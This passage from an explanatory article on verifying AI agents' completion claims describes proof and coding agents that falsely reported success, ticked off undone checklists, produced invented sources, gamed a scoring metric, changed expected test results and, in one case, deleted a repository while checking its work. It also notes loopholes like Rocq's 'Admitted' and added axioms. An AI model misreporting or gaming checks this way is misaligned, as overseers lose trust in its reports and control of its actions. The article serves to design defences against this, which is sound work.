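| Not checked | It could have led a reviewer to the new error |
| False-pass rate | No, though a high one would have been a reason to look |

Without the held-out test, the status would have been "accepted" with no change to the other fields. Gao had fixed one check before any model attempted the task, so it could not have been written in response to the trick, and it rejected Qwen's patch while accepting Devstral's. The "not checked" line is more vulnerable to hindsight, because somebody would have had to think in advance of outputs that can't flush.

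Most of the other fields protect against different faults, such as a stale result or a loosened test. An ordinary log wouldn't have helped either, because only a trace of individual calls showed that the explicit flush did nothing.

An agent can also misreport a record that is correct. In a separate test, Gao asked two models to interpret the results of 16 checks, varying separately whether the models received the results and a description of the problem. Of the 128 outputs, 122 gave a usable verdict, and all 122 verdicts were correct. But only 95 of the 128 outputs also got the facts right and stayed within what the evidence supported. Sixteen misstated facts and another 11 claimed too much.

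Both models are small, so current leading models may do better. Even so, a program should record what ran and what passed by copying it from the test results. An agent can add an explanation, but readers shouldn't have to depend on it for those facts.

### Two working designs

*Math Foundation Formalization Agent* (Xie, Dou and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes mathematical proofs for Rocq, a program that checks them. In early trials the agent reported success when some theorems were still unproved, or when it had compiled a test file of its own instead of the file it was supposed to finish. The researchers then stopped letting the model decide when it was finished. Any edit to the source now cancels the previous compiler result, and the agent can't finish a proof task until the file compiles again.

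Successful compilation doesn't show that a theorem has been proved, because Rocq accepts the command `Admitted` in place of a proof. The agent's control program finds each requested theorem in the intended file and checks that it has a complete proof. If anything is missing, the program reports it to the model and the work continues. Every run, including failed ones, produces a summary file.

Xie and colleagues list remaining gaps in the design. When the task is to prove a theorem, the program doesn't reject a new axiom elsewhere in the file, so an agent could state the hard part as an axiom and prove the theorem from it. When the task is only to compile a file, unfinished proofs pass. The agent also shortens its conversation history to save space, and it may keep an old task's description instead of the current one. It could then work towards the wrong requirement, which a check on the proof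 alone might not reveal. The paper doesn't compare false reports before and after the new rules, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

Jarmak's design covers a wider range of work with the rule that completion claims "must resolve to inspectable state". For a code change, a reviewer or program compares the starting and final versions and runs the tests on the final one. For a change to a database's structure, they inspect the resulting structure and try the change on a separate copy. For a change to a cloud service's settings, they read the settings back from the service. For a written report, they check it against the underlying records. Jarmak applied this rule to a reference list that an AI research system had produced, and found invented sources and real ones that didn't support the claims.

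The rule also helps when one agent takes over from another. Jarmak retells a developer's account of an agent that resumed a task with a nearly finished checklist and no unsaved changes. The earlier attempt had changed nothing, but the agent ticked off the remaining steps and declared the task complete. Comparing the starting and current versions would have exposed the mistake in seconds. Much of the support for the rule comes from accounts like this one, so it is sound engineering practice, but its effect has not been measured.

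### What to leave behind

Teams shouldn't make one percentage the target. Jarmak once used a scoring program that rewarded agents for the share of relevant material they returned. An agent could get a perfect score by returning the entire project, and Jarmak withdrew the measure the next day. A completion signal of "95% of requirements met" would have a further problem, because the unmet 5% might be the instruction not to email customers.

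Silent retries should not carry over either. A team may need to repeat a check after a server fault, but the record should number every run and show whether the work changed between runs. Otherwise, as Jarmak points out, a system that retries until something passes will accept work that passed by luck.

Skipped checks shouldn't count as passes. When a change doesn't need the full tests, such as a spelling correction, the completion record can mark them "not needed" and name the rule that excused them, as long as the agent can't invoke that rule itself.

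The worker also should not supply the badge, whether it is an image or a ticked checklist. A page that displays a completion mark should fetch it from the issuer, using the version's ID. These four warnings come mostly from CI, but retries are more dangerous with agents, as the earlier calculation of 50 attempts at an impossible task shows.

### Ritual, gaming and cost

People who have to fill in records may treat them as a ritual. Brandes tested a template for decision records on 164 deliberately damaged examples. The template's automatic check rejected all 51 that lacked a required section and none of the other 113. It even accepted a record whose claim, rule and scope were all empty. European law requires online platforms to explain why they restrict content, but in 18 of 25 published explanations that Brandes sampled, no free text explained why the item broke the rule.

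Staff may also shape records to look good. Brandes reports that some of the 100 practitioners surveyed for *Accountability Capture* (2025) described colleagues who adjusted what they recorded and when, or falsified records. However, most of those who reported a change in their organization considered the change positive.

The best protection is probably to let programs fill in the version, the attempts and the results. The requirement and the list of unchecked items still need judgement, and they are most likely to be filled in by rote. A false record can pass any check that reads only the record, so somebody should regularly compare a few records with the work itself.

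Agents may learn to satisfy the record instead of the requirement. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists behaviours that can lead to this, including changing expected results and reasoning about hidden tests when choosing a patch. Some of the flagged behaviour may be harmless, such as an agent adding a test to a folder it wasn't supposed to change. In *Truthgate*, four versions of a one-sentence notice each reduced cheating by Claude Sonnet by 64% to 95%, without a measurable drop in honest passes. The notice is worth copying, but the result covers one model, and some cheating remained. Developers who also train a model to earn accepted records should keep the held-out acceptance tests out of the training.

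Most people will still read only the colour, even with a longer record, so the colour has to depend on the record's fields. A program can refuse to merge a change or send a payment unless the version matches and every required check has passed. It can show amber when an important requirement is on the unchecked list. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (Nguyen and Tran, 2026) describes a system in which agents may only propose that a task is complete. A verifier that can't edit the work decides whether it is, and never reports skipped or blocked checks as success.

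Checks also cost money. In the comparison of 17 designs, adding a separate critic raised the total cost by 13% to 25% on Terminal-Bench and by no more than 4% on SWE-bench Verified, partly because the critic was a cheap model. Rejecting the agent's claim and making it recheck its own work added 48% to 76%, and most versions of this produced smaller average gains. This is good evidence for spending money on a separate critic before spending it on having the agent recheck its own work.

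Extra checking can also damage good work. In the same study, an agent told to verify its work deleted a code repository to prepare for another test. This removed a script the task needed, so the agent failed a task it had passed without the instructions. Another agent left its test files in the finished product. Checks that change anything should therefore run on a copy.

A gate can also block too much. Nguyen and Tran ran a second, experimental checker alongside their main one without letting it block anything. Of the 518 cases it would have blocked, only two should have been blocked, so they kept it advisory. The figure comes from a single project, but it shows why a new checker should run for a while without blocking anything. A team can also reserve the full record for work that is hard to undo, such as refunds and public releases, and accept a spelling correction with only a version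 and a test result.
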